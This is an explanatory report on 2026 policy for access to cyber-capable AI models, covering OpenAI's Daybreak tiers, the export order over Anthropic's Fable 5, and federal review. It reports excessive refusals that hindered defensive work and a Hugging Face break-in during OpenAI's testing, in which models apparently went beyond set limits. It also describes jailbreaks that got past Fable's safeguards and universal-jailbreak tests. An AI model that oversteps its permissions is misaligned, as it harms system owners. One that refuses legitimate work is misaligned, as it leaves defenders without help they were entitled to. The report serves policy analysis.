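In May, approval for the top tier mainly gave users a model that refused fewer requests, but by November it also gave them a more capable one. GPT-6 Cyber solved 48.5% of the tasks in ExploitGym, a test of exploit building, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber's cyber ability as Critical, the highest level in its safety framework.

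### One flaw, three answers

In December 2025 the developers of React, which many websites use, announced a flaw that let attackers run their own commands on a server. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares how its models handled two requests about this flaw that a defender might make after installing the fix, to check that it works.

OpenAI first asked for a working exploit, with instructions. The ordinary GPT-5.5 either stopped the conversation with a warning or declined and offered safer help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions of React and rules for detecting attacks. The same model with Trusted Access wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on.

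OpenAI then asked for a test of the exploit on a live website. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access refused but offered to help find vulnerable systems and plan a check that didn't involve an attack. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program to attack the site, tried it on OpenAI's own vulnerable test server, broke in and read details of the server's operating system.

The middle tier therefore allowed building an exploit but not using it on a live system. A customer who has the exploit can still run it without the model's help, though the restriction makes attacks on many sites harder to automate. In the top tier, OpenAI's request named a website but did not include whether the owner had agreed to the test. The model answered fully anyway, so protection depended on how well OpenAI had vetted the customer and whether it would notice misuse.

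By August OpenAI had put the programme under the name Daybreak, its range of cybersecurity products, and divided it into two tiers. Daybreak Blue loosens the safeguards on ordinary models, and Daybreak Red adds the cyber models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each combination answered a set of advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack:

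| Model and access | Requests answered |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue made almost no difference in this test because it removes only one of OpenAI's two layers of safeguards. It turns off the separate filters that screen requests, but GPT-5.6 Sol, an ordinary model, was also trained to refuse some requests and still does. OpenAI chose requests of the kind that Red is for, so the test doesn't measure how much Blue helps with everyday defensive work such as analysing malware.

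### The tiers for GPT-6 models

OpenAI's help page gave these rules at the end of November:

| Model | Ordinary access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 models | Standard safeguards | Usually standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Available |
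| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Requires separate approval |

The exception in the Blue column is for people whose organisation also has Red approval. They can get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-6.1 models, but not from the GPT-6.2 models.

GPT-6 Astra shows why OpenAI became stricter. In August the company delayed the model's release because the model had reached critical hacking ability in tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model* reports that the public version helps review and repair code but refuses to write exploits, even to prove that a flaw is real.

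A researcher who works alone can apply for Blue. OpenAI requires her to be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key, which is much harder to steal remotely than a password. Blue gives her looser safeguards on older models but not on the newest ones. She can't apply for Red, although the August announcement offered both tiers to approved individuals. Some individuals have Red as an exception.

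Organisations apply by describing their security work and the people who will do it. OpenAI considers their identity, the risk, the intended use and their "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Unlike an identity check, this last criterion is a matter of judgement, and it will tend to favour large security companies over a town's two-person IT department. Paying for a contract doesn't guarantee approval. Members may use their access only for internal work on systems they own or have permission to test, and may not resell it or build it into a product for customers.

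### Why OpenAI wants to see the work

A customer might ask a model four questions on different days: which software version a server is running, which flaws that version has, how to test for one of them, and how to clear the server's logs. An administrator might ask any one of these, but together they look like a plan for a break-in. The provider can recognise that pattern only if it can connect the requests.

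Some business customers have Zero Data Retention, which means OpenAI doesn't keep their requests or the answers. A hospital might want this to protect patient records. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company's existing checks for these customers examined each interaction separately. In April the company therefore warned that it might limit their access to its more permissive models. It gave the same warning to customers who come through other companies' platforms, where it may know less about who is asking and why because it doesn't necessarily see what the platform knows about them.

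Anthropic addressed this problem with its 30-day retention rule. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026) describes an alternative that OpenAI announced in August, Private Safety Processing. An automated system looks for patterns across related requests, which stay on the customer's own computers or, in a planned version, in encrypted storage at OpenAI. If it finds a likely problem, it sends OpenAI the type of activity detected but not the text. The customer can then investigate the alert and share details to contest a decision.

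This protects privacy better, but OpenAI's staff can't read the requests to check whether an alert is false. They depend on customers to show them the evidence, which only honest customers have a reason to do. OpenAI still considers the system good enough for its strongest model, GPT-6 Cyber, because customers without data retention must set it up before they can use that model. The limits on other platforms have also loosened, and approved customers can now use GPT-5.6-Cyber through Amazon's cloud.

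### Applying or being invited

Differential access means giving defenders better access than attackers. Two ways to do this are inviting a few partners and verifying many applicants, and they have different drawbacks.

- **Privacy.** An invited company negotiates a contract. An individual applicant to Daybreak must give an identity document to a company she may never have heard of, so a researcher who works only under a pseudonym can't join.
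- **Speed.** A computer can check a passport in minutes, whereas choosing partners takes meetings. But OpenAI also reviews applications and warned in April that admitting people would take time. Neither method helps a company that discovers a break-in tonight and has no access yet.
- **Error.** Anthropic was unlikely to invite a criminal gang, but choosing its partners did not keep out the uninvited users of Mythos Preview. OpenAI knows more about each individual it admits, but a passport doesn't show what its holder intends. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that the checks won't prevent all misuse.
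- **Coverage.** Project Glasswing had about 200 members. OpenAI said in November that "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak, though it gave no exact number. Defenders also have to know that they can apply. Willison, who writes regularly about AI models, had missed the February launch.

Verification therefore suits abilities that would help an attacker only moderately, because it reaches far more defenders than selecting customers does, and a wrong approval does limited harm. For the most dangerous abilities, one wrong approval may do more harm than a hundred wrong refusals. OpenAI seems to agree, since it now selects the customers who may use GPT-6 Cyber. Anthropic moved the other way in October, when it opened its Mythos models to applicants. Both companies now have a broad lower tier and a small top tier.

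A developer can also keep its model to itself and do the security work for others. OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber to search for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. It prepared patches for 948 potential flaws for $1.2 million, or about $1,300 each, according to a TechCrunch report summarised in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. The kernel's maintainers didn't have to apply for access or trust a new tool with their accounts. This works well for open-source code, which anyone can read, but a company would have to show OpenAI its private code. OpenAI would also decide whose software to examine first.

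### What defenders report

Security companies in the programme generally find the models useful. Cato Networks, a network security company, told CyberScoop that GPT-5.5 found bugs its staff had missed and helped rank them for repair (*Where’s the Trump administration line on AI regulation?*). Other users in the article complained about cost and about safeguards that hindered defensive work without preventing it. Eran Kinsbruner of the security company Checkmarx objected that he could scan files on his own computer but not code on sites such as GitHub, where most companies keep it. One scan ran for 26 minutes, nearly used up his allowance and produced only an outline of possible threats.

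In August Axios reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across frontier models. OpenAI acknowledged that researchers had run into persistent refusals with GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model made for customers it had already vetted. In OpenAI's own test, the model refused about 43% of advanced requests. Some refusals happen because Daybreak is off. Approval has no effect until an administrator turns it on, and in OpenAI's programming app it is off by default for each request.

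GPT-5.6-Cyber fixed much of this for Red customers. But some researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Blue leave them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Their complaint is strongest for people who work alone, since they cannot apply for Red.

Verification mistakes are hard to correct. In August OpenAI said that applicants who failed could not retry or appeal, and that its support staff could not overrule or explain a result. The company also removed some individuals from Blue after finding a fault in its verification process. It apologised and invited them to apply again, but did not promise to restore their access. By contrast, customers whose accounts OpenAI deactivates can appeal.

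There is little public evidence about misuse by approved customers. OpenAI's announcements of February, April, May and August don't describe anyone misusing or reselling access, but a company has little reason to mention such cases in a product launch. Resale is a realistic risk, given the covert trade in access to Claude. The physical security keys make accounts harder to share, but they don't stop an approved person from running requests for somebody else.

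The best-documented harm, a break-in at Hugging Face, came from OpenAI's own testing. The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, according to Shivam in *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge*. Vetting customers would not have prevented this, because no customer was involved. OpenAI has since trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the limits a user sets, partly in a simulation of that incident. In one test, the model left a forbidden system alone 99.93% of the time without special safety instructions, and every time with them.

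## The export-control order that took two models offline

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote the rules for access to their strongest models and chose who got it. For 18 days in June 2026, the US Commerce Department overrode Anthropic's choices with an export-control order. The order concerned only foreigners, but it took Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 offline for every customer, including Americans.

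### The shutdown and its reversal

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday, June 9. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time that Friday, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, anywhere in the world. The rule covered everyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, including Anthropic's foreign staff. According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed.

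A provider can roughly block a country by checking where connections come from. It can't identify nationality this way, because a Canadian in Chicago and her American colleague at the next desk connect from the same place. The order took effect immediately, and according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that night. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

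| Date | Decision | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models | The public | Members of Project Glasswing |
| June 12 | Commerce Department issues the order | Nobody | Nobody |
| June 26 | Department eases the order | Nobody | Approved US organisations |
| June 30 | Department withdraws the order | The public, from July 1 | Approved US organisations, with others to follow |

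On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter with a list of approved organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list included more than 100 companies and federal agencies. They could let their foreign employees use Mythos 5, and Anthropic's foreign staff also regained access. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list left out many members of Project Glasswing.

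All the foreign members had to wait. After weeks of negotiations, Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June. The EU lost that access days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute lost access while it was evaluating the models. The institute had helped Anthropic test Fable's safeguards before the release, so the order shut out an allied body that was well placed to judge the security problem that prompted it.

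*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and a reason for the EU to secure its own AI. G7 governments discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give certain countries access. Chatham House expects this to increase fears of a security gap between countries with access and those without.

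After June 30, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to a French power company, for example. But at first it restored access only to the approved US organisations, and it kept coordinating with the government about the foreign ones. American officials therefore kept some influence over foreign access after their order ended. Anthropic's October rules made that influence more regular by having the company and the government review applications for its top tier together.

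American businesses with foreign staff had a different problem, because their employees might have been using Fable without choosing it or even knowing its name. A company might have built the model into a sales tool or a programming assistant, for example. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's advice to clients, recommends tracing all such uses of the model in a company's software, because a foreign employee's indirect use could also count as an export.

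*The Fable Fiasco*, a critique by the think tank R Street Institute, argues that export controls can work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as goods that inspectors can track by serial number. The shutdown is evidence against this, because Anthropic's servers were a chokepoint and the company cut off every user within hours, though the order failed to separate one group of users from another.

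### The report from Amazon

The government acted after it learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it had no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate.

The two sides described the finding very differently. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the government's case came from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said a "highly credible trusted partner" had demonstrated a bypass that made a cyber weapon operable. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable, Anthropic refused, and the government issued the order reluctantly, as a last resort.

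Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, described a narrow technique that had revealed a few minor, previously known flaws. The company said it had received only verbal evidence from the government and that the letter gave no details of the concern. Bove cites a Politico report that officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Both accounts can be true, since officials may have asked without giving the company much evidence.

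Anthropic didn't mention the exploit code in its first statement but acknowledged it on June 30. By then the company had tried to reproduce Amazon's results with other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models.

If those tests are right, the results in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from a downloadable model. But the tests covered only the flaws described in the report. Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed no ability unique to its Mythos-class models, and outsiders had little way to check this.

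Most independent commentators favoured Anthropic, though few knew the details. More than 120 security and technology professionals signed an open letter dated June 14 asking the government to lift the order, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. They had had only two days to consider the evidence, which was mostly secret. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* called the bypass "minor" at most, but said its knowledge of the specifics was very limited. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, called the severity contested and reported that researchers at several other companies had also got past the safeguards.

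Later tests of rival models bear on whether the government was right to single out Fable. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that a nonprofit tried 1,500 attacks on each of four leading models in July. The nonprofit was looking for universal jailbreaks, which it defined as attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Approximate cost of finding one |
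|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The tests took place after Anthropic had strengthened Fable's safeguards, and Amazon's method was a narrow jailbreak, not a universal one, so the tests can't show that the June finding was harmless. They do suggest that the government wasn't applying a general rule to every model with weak safeguards. Such a rule would also need to consider hacking ability, since a jailbreak matters less on a model that is worse at hacking.

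Retaliation was a plausible explanation for the order, given Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Officials reportedly had no plans for similar orders against other models with comparable skills, and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. The government's later behaviour fits this explanation less well. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that officials told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their concerns. They did so within three weeks. The government also persuaded OpenAI, which had no quarrel with the Pentagon, to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

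The government said it feared that military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and other countries would misuse the models. The fear had some basis, since by Anthropic's account a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code for espionage in 2025. Lutnick did not explain in the letter what such agencies could do with Fable that they couldn't do with the models still on sale.

### Is using a model an export?

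Export control normally works from a list. A company looks up how the government classifies its product, and the classification and destination usually determine whether it needs a licence. Frontier models were not on the list. A Biden administration rule of January 2025 covered model weights, but the Trump administration stopped enforcing it and announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

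An is-informed letter doesn't depend on the list. The department privately tells one company that certain transactions now need a licence, and the requirement applies without a published draft or public comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has used such letters fairly regularly, often before a public rule, to stop chip companies from supplying particular customers in China. The letter to Anthropic was unprecedented in its breadth because it covered every foreign national in the world.

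Lutnick cited two authorities:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

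Both deal with exports and similar transfers. Suppose a programmer in Canada types a question into Fable and reads the answer. The order is lawful as applied to her only if Anthropic has exported something.

She doesn't receive the weights, which stay on the servers. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest case for export control. If Anthropic gives them to a foreign engineer in its California office, that is probably a deemed export. A control on weights would therefore affect some of Anthropic's staff, possibly including researchers the company needed to repair the safeguards, but no ordinary customers.

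She does receive an answer, and that answer could be controlled technology if Fable explained how to build a system for making or operating intrusion software. The American control list includes such systems, and the regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Treating answers as technology is the government's best route to controlling what a hosted model gives its users, but it would cover only dangerous answers. Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled item that they would help to make, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out.

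The order mainly took away her use of the model, which conflicts with the department's own precedents. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, its export bureau said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on the opinions ever since, and the bureau still had them on its website in June. A deemed export requires a release of technology, and in 2016 the bureau explained that potential access is not a release. The bureau can change its position, but it would normally have to explain why, and the letter contained no explanation.

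The department's best reply may be that users can slowly copy a model through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer turns into object code, the form it runs. A skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, yet the regulations exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. If that possibility doesn't bring object code under the rule, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make every use of a model an export.

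The objection to the order's breadth is also strong. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in particular countries, and most foreigners have no connection with such work. The government could argue that Chinese companies hide behind accounts in other countries, as Anthropic's distillation reports show. That would justify checking customers much more carefully, but it's a poor reason to exclude Anthropic's Canadian employees. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the department's fear a factual basis, but considers a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

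On June 18, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, questioned whether the department had gone through the interagency review and public notice that the 2018 act requires before it identifies an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked what evidence it had used and which official could restore access. The department can answer that Congress allowed interim controls, which would be of little use if they had to wait for public comment. It is hard to predict how a court would decide this.

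Another argument is that the regulations exempt software that its maker has disseminated widely, and Fable was open to the public. This argument is weaker because it conflicts with the best one against the order, that customers never received the model. If they didn't receive it, Anthropic can hardly have disseminated it.

### The lawsuit and the bill

Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and relied on Anthropic's models. Some of its programmers are Canadians working from Canada. On June 23 it asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime.

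According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable and argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act. Legion also argued that a model and its answers are "informational materials", which the president can't restrict under his emergency economic powers. This last argument seems the least promising, because that limit is in a statute Lutnick hadn't relied on.

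A week after Legion filed *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, the department withdrew its order, the main thing the company wanted the court to set aside. Courts sometimes continue with such a case if the government might repeat what it did, and Lutnick had kept that option. But Legion had regained access to Fable, and the suit has produced no known ruling on whether remote use of a model is an export, so the next company to receive such a letter would face the same uncertainty.

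Congress could settle the question by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would authorise the department to license remote access to controlled items as well as their export. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Critics of the order saw the bill as a sign that the department lacked this power. The bill is supporting evidence at most, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power that an agency already has. It was mainly meant to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in foreign data centres.

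In late November, Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* still described the Remote Access Security Act as passed only by the House. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to add three bills on chip exports to the annual defence legislation. The act is not among the three named in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

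Meanwhile the department restricted remote use of chips without calling the use an export. Under a rule it released on November 16, a company needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a foreign data centre that rents large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, among others. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) explains that the licence applies to the shipment. This method avoids the legal difficulty of the June order, but it can't restrict use of a model on an American server, because only the model's answers leave the country.

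### What Anthropic agreed to

Lutnick withdrew the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for its current and future models. He wrote that the department could reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

Anthropic also promised designated agencies expanded early access to any model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security. The agencies could test the model and its safeguards before a broad release, with help from Anthropic's staff. The company offered advance copies of its threat reports and computing power for government research. It presented these promises as part of a voluntary approach like the one in the June 2 executive order. But Anthropic had just lost its two best models for 18 days and was preparing to sell shares to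 the public, so it wasn't negotiating freely.

The immediate fix was a new classifier, which Anthropic said blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Fable's classifiers already blocked many harmless requests as a precaution, and the new one interrupted routine programming more often, though Anthropic didn't say how much more often. In July it put debugging on its list of benign uses that the classifiers were not supposed to block, so by its own standard these interruptions were mistakes.

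The new classifier may have added little security. Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had found could identify the same flaws. Opus has its own safeguards, but if Anthropic's tests were right, the classifier mostly kept Fable from doing what other models would still do. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, examined the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, which makes the department's original order harder to explain.

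### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to measure how bad the bypass was. CNAS proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on models from several companies and rate their severity. The government would then match its response to the rating, from asking for a repair to cutting off public access.

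Four days later Anthropic proposed its own scale, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It published a fuller version in July. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of a similar framework. The Tom's Hardware article *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* noted the resemblance but could not confirm that Anthropic had contributed.

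| What the scale measures | CNAS, June | Anthropic, July | Frontier Model Forum, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much an attacker gains over existing tools | Unlocks | Capability gain | Capability gain |
| How many kinds of task it works on | Universality | Breadth | Capability scope |
| Whether it works in long conversations and autonomous tasks | Depth | No separate score | No separate score |
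| How little effort an attack takes | No separate score | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment |
| How easily others can get the technique | Diffusion | Discoverability | Ease of discovery |

On Anthropic's scale, the four scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is several times more serious than the one below. Staff may raise the level if it seems too low, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0.

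Capability gain depends on what tools exist at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell just before that would have been serious, because nothing else could find it. The same jailbreak would rate 0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, that bypass would presumably also rate 0, since weaker models could do the same, a convenient result for the company that drafted the scale. The principle is still sound, and CNAS independently included it by asking whether a jailbreak gives people abilities they couldn't otherwise get. But the score depends heavily on who chooses the models for comparison and how hard they try to get the same result from them. Under the CNAS proposal, government agencies would choose and test those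 models. Anthropic designed its scale for developers and governments to share, but a rating wouldn't bind either of them, so it could not have prevented Lutnick's letter.

The Frontier Model Forum is taking comments on its version until December 21, 2026, and advises against relying on it before then.

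## Voluntary federal review: the executive order and the accord

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department's letter took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. The order invites AI developers to show the government their strongest models before release, but they are free to decline.

Government testers had already seen some models this way. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements with the department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, since 2024, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The order added a secret threshold for hacking ability and let officials help choose each model's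 first customers.

### The procedure on paper

Under the order, a developer that suspects its nearly finished model is very good at hacking can ask the government whether the model counts as a covered frontier model. Officials test it with a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether it passes the threshold. The director consults the national cyber director, the president's science and technology adviser and the head of CISA.

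If the model passes, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules that protect its trade secrets. The developer and the government also jointly choose "trusted partners", who receive the model early so that they can secure critical infrastructure.

In the text published in the Federal Register, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to the trusted partners. News reports often describe them instead as the wait before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model to themselves. A developer that submitted a model on March 1 could expect partners to be using it by March 31, but it would have no date for public release.

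The order also gives no criteria for choosing partners, as Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) points out. The closest it comes is a section that asks officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. These organisations are much smaller than most of those Anthropic picked for Project Glasswing.

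Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* that leaving the choice so open risked "potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was in such a conflict at the time, suing the government over its designation as a supply chain risk.

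### How 90 days became 30

The push for an order followed Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and outgoing Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of Wall Street firms about the model, according to Fortune (2026). Tom's Hardware describes reports that officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a possible order that spring, and that an early draft would have made the review mandatory.

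By May the draft gave the government up to 90 days with each model, but Trump abandoned it. Some industry officials had pushed to cut the period to 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis from a Washington lobbying firm. Mondaq's article attributes the final 30 days to a compromise between administration officials worried about national security and others opposed to regulation.

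Officials tried to influence access before they had a procedure for doing so. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos Preview to another 70 organisations. It cited national security and, as a customer worried about its own service, also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government. On the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations. It is unclear whether the White House had dropped its objection by then.

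Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order. OpenAI published a paper the same day calling for mandatory testing of the most powerful models by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Decoder noted that OpenAI also had a business interest in mandatory testing, since large, well-funded companies can afford it more easily than small ones. But about a week after the order, the White House issued a directive that weakened the center, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

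### Twenty customers for GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models on June 26 but, at the government's request, first released them only to a small group of customers. Kundu (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, relays a report that Sam Altman told staff the administration would approve these customers case by case. The stated aim was to let intelligence agencies identify threats before hostile governments obtained the technology. Also on June 26, Lutnick sent Anthropic his list of organisations that could use Mythos 5, so for a short time officials were approving the customers of both companies.

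The government's criteria were unclear. OpenAI executives said they sent officials a list and received feedback on it, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*. About 20 partners got access.

The agencies involved were not the ones that lead the process under the order, and the framework the order called for was not due until August 1.

| | Under the order | With GPT-5.6 |
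|---|---|---|
| Officials in charge | NSA director decides whether the model is covered | White House cyber and science offices raised concerns, Commerce Department cleared the release |
| Test | Classified benchmark | No standard framework yet |
| First customers | Developer and government choose together | OpenAI proposed, officials approved case by case |
| Time | Up to 30 days before partners get the model, no limit afterwards | 13 days from limited to public release |

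OpenAI complied but called the arrangement a short-term step. It wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from developers, businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6*, Altman said extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers".

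Altman was right to separate testing models from choosing who gets them first. The government has a good claim to test models, because its agencies know things about foreign hackers that a company doesn't. That knowledge doesn't make officials good judges of which bank or software company should get a commercial product first, and the power to choose lets them hand out favours. But OpenAI itself chooses the customers for its cyber models, so its objection was to the government making that choice.

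The Commerce Department cleared the models for wide release in early July, according to *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026), and OpenAI released them to the public on July 9. On July 21, Google said it had also given the government a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, before release.

### Gold Eagle

The order also directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse coordinates searches for software flaws, so that organisations don't all scan the same code and leave the rest unchecked. It also checks that reported flaws are real, decides which to fix first and helps distribute the repairs.

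The White House launched a programme called Gold Eagle that summer to coordinate AI-powered cyber defence. The Next Web describes it as a companion to the review framework, because Gold Eagle finds vulnerabilities and the framework determines which models need a review before release.

A working clearinghouse would make access to the models less important. A rural hospital with no security staff couldn't do much with Mythos 5, but it could install a fix that someone else had found with it. But finding flaws is no longer the slow part. Some open-source maintainers were already overloaded with Anthropic's reports, and another body that ranks and forwards reports wouldn't give volunteers more time to fix the flaws.

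Another problem is that a company reporting an unrepaired flaw has to trust the NSA not to use it before it is fixed. The order has the Treasury consult the NSA when it sets up the clearinghouse, and part of the NSA's work is breaking into foreign computers.

### A framework that only participants can read

On August 3 the White House said it had finished the review framework on time but would not say what was in it or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials went through the framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies taking part in the process would get the details. Allied governments didn't know whether they could qualify as trusted partners.

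Some of the contents leaked. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), a second-hand summary of Axios' reporting, describes officials testing each model in a secure environment for 30 days, while the developer's employees have only limited use of it. If that is right, a developer under review loses a month's sales, and its engineers go a month without full use of their best tool.

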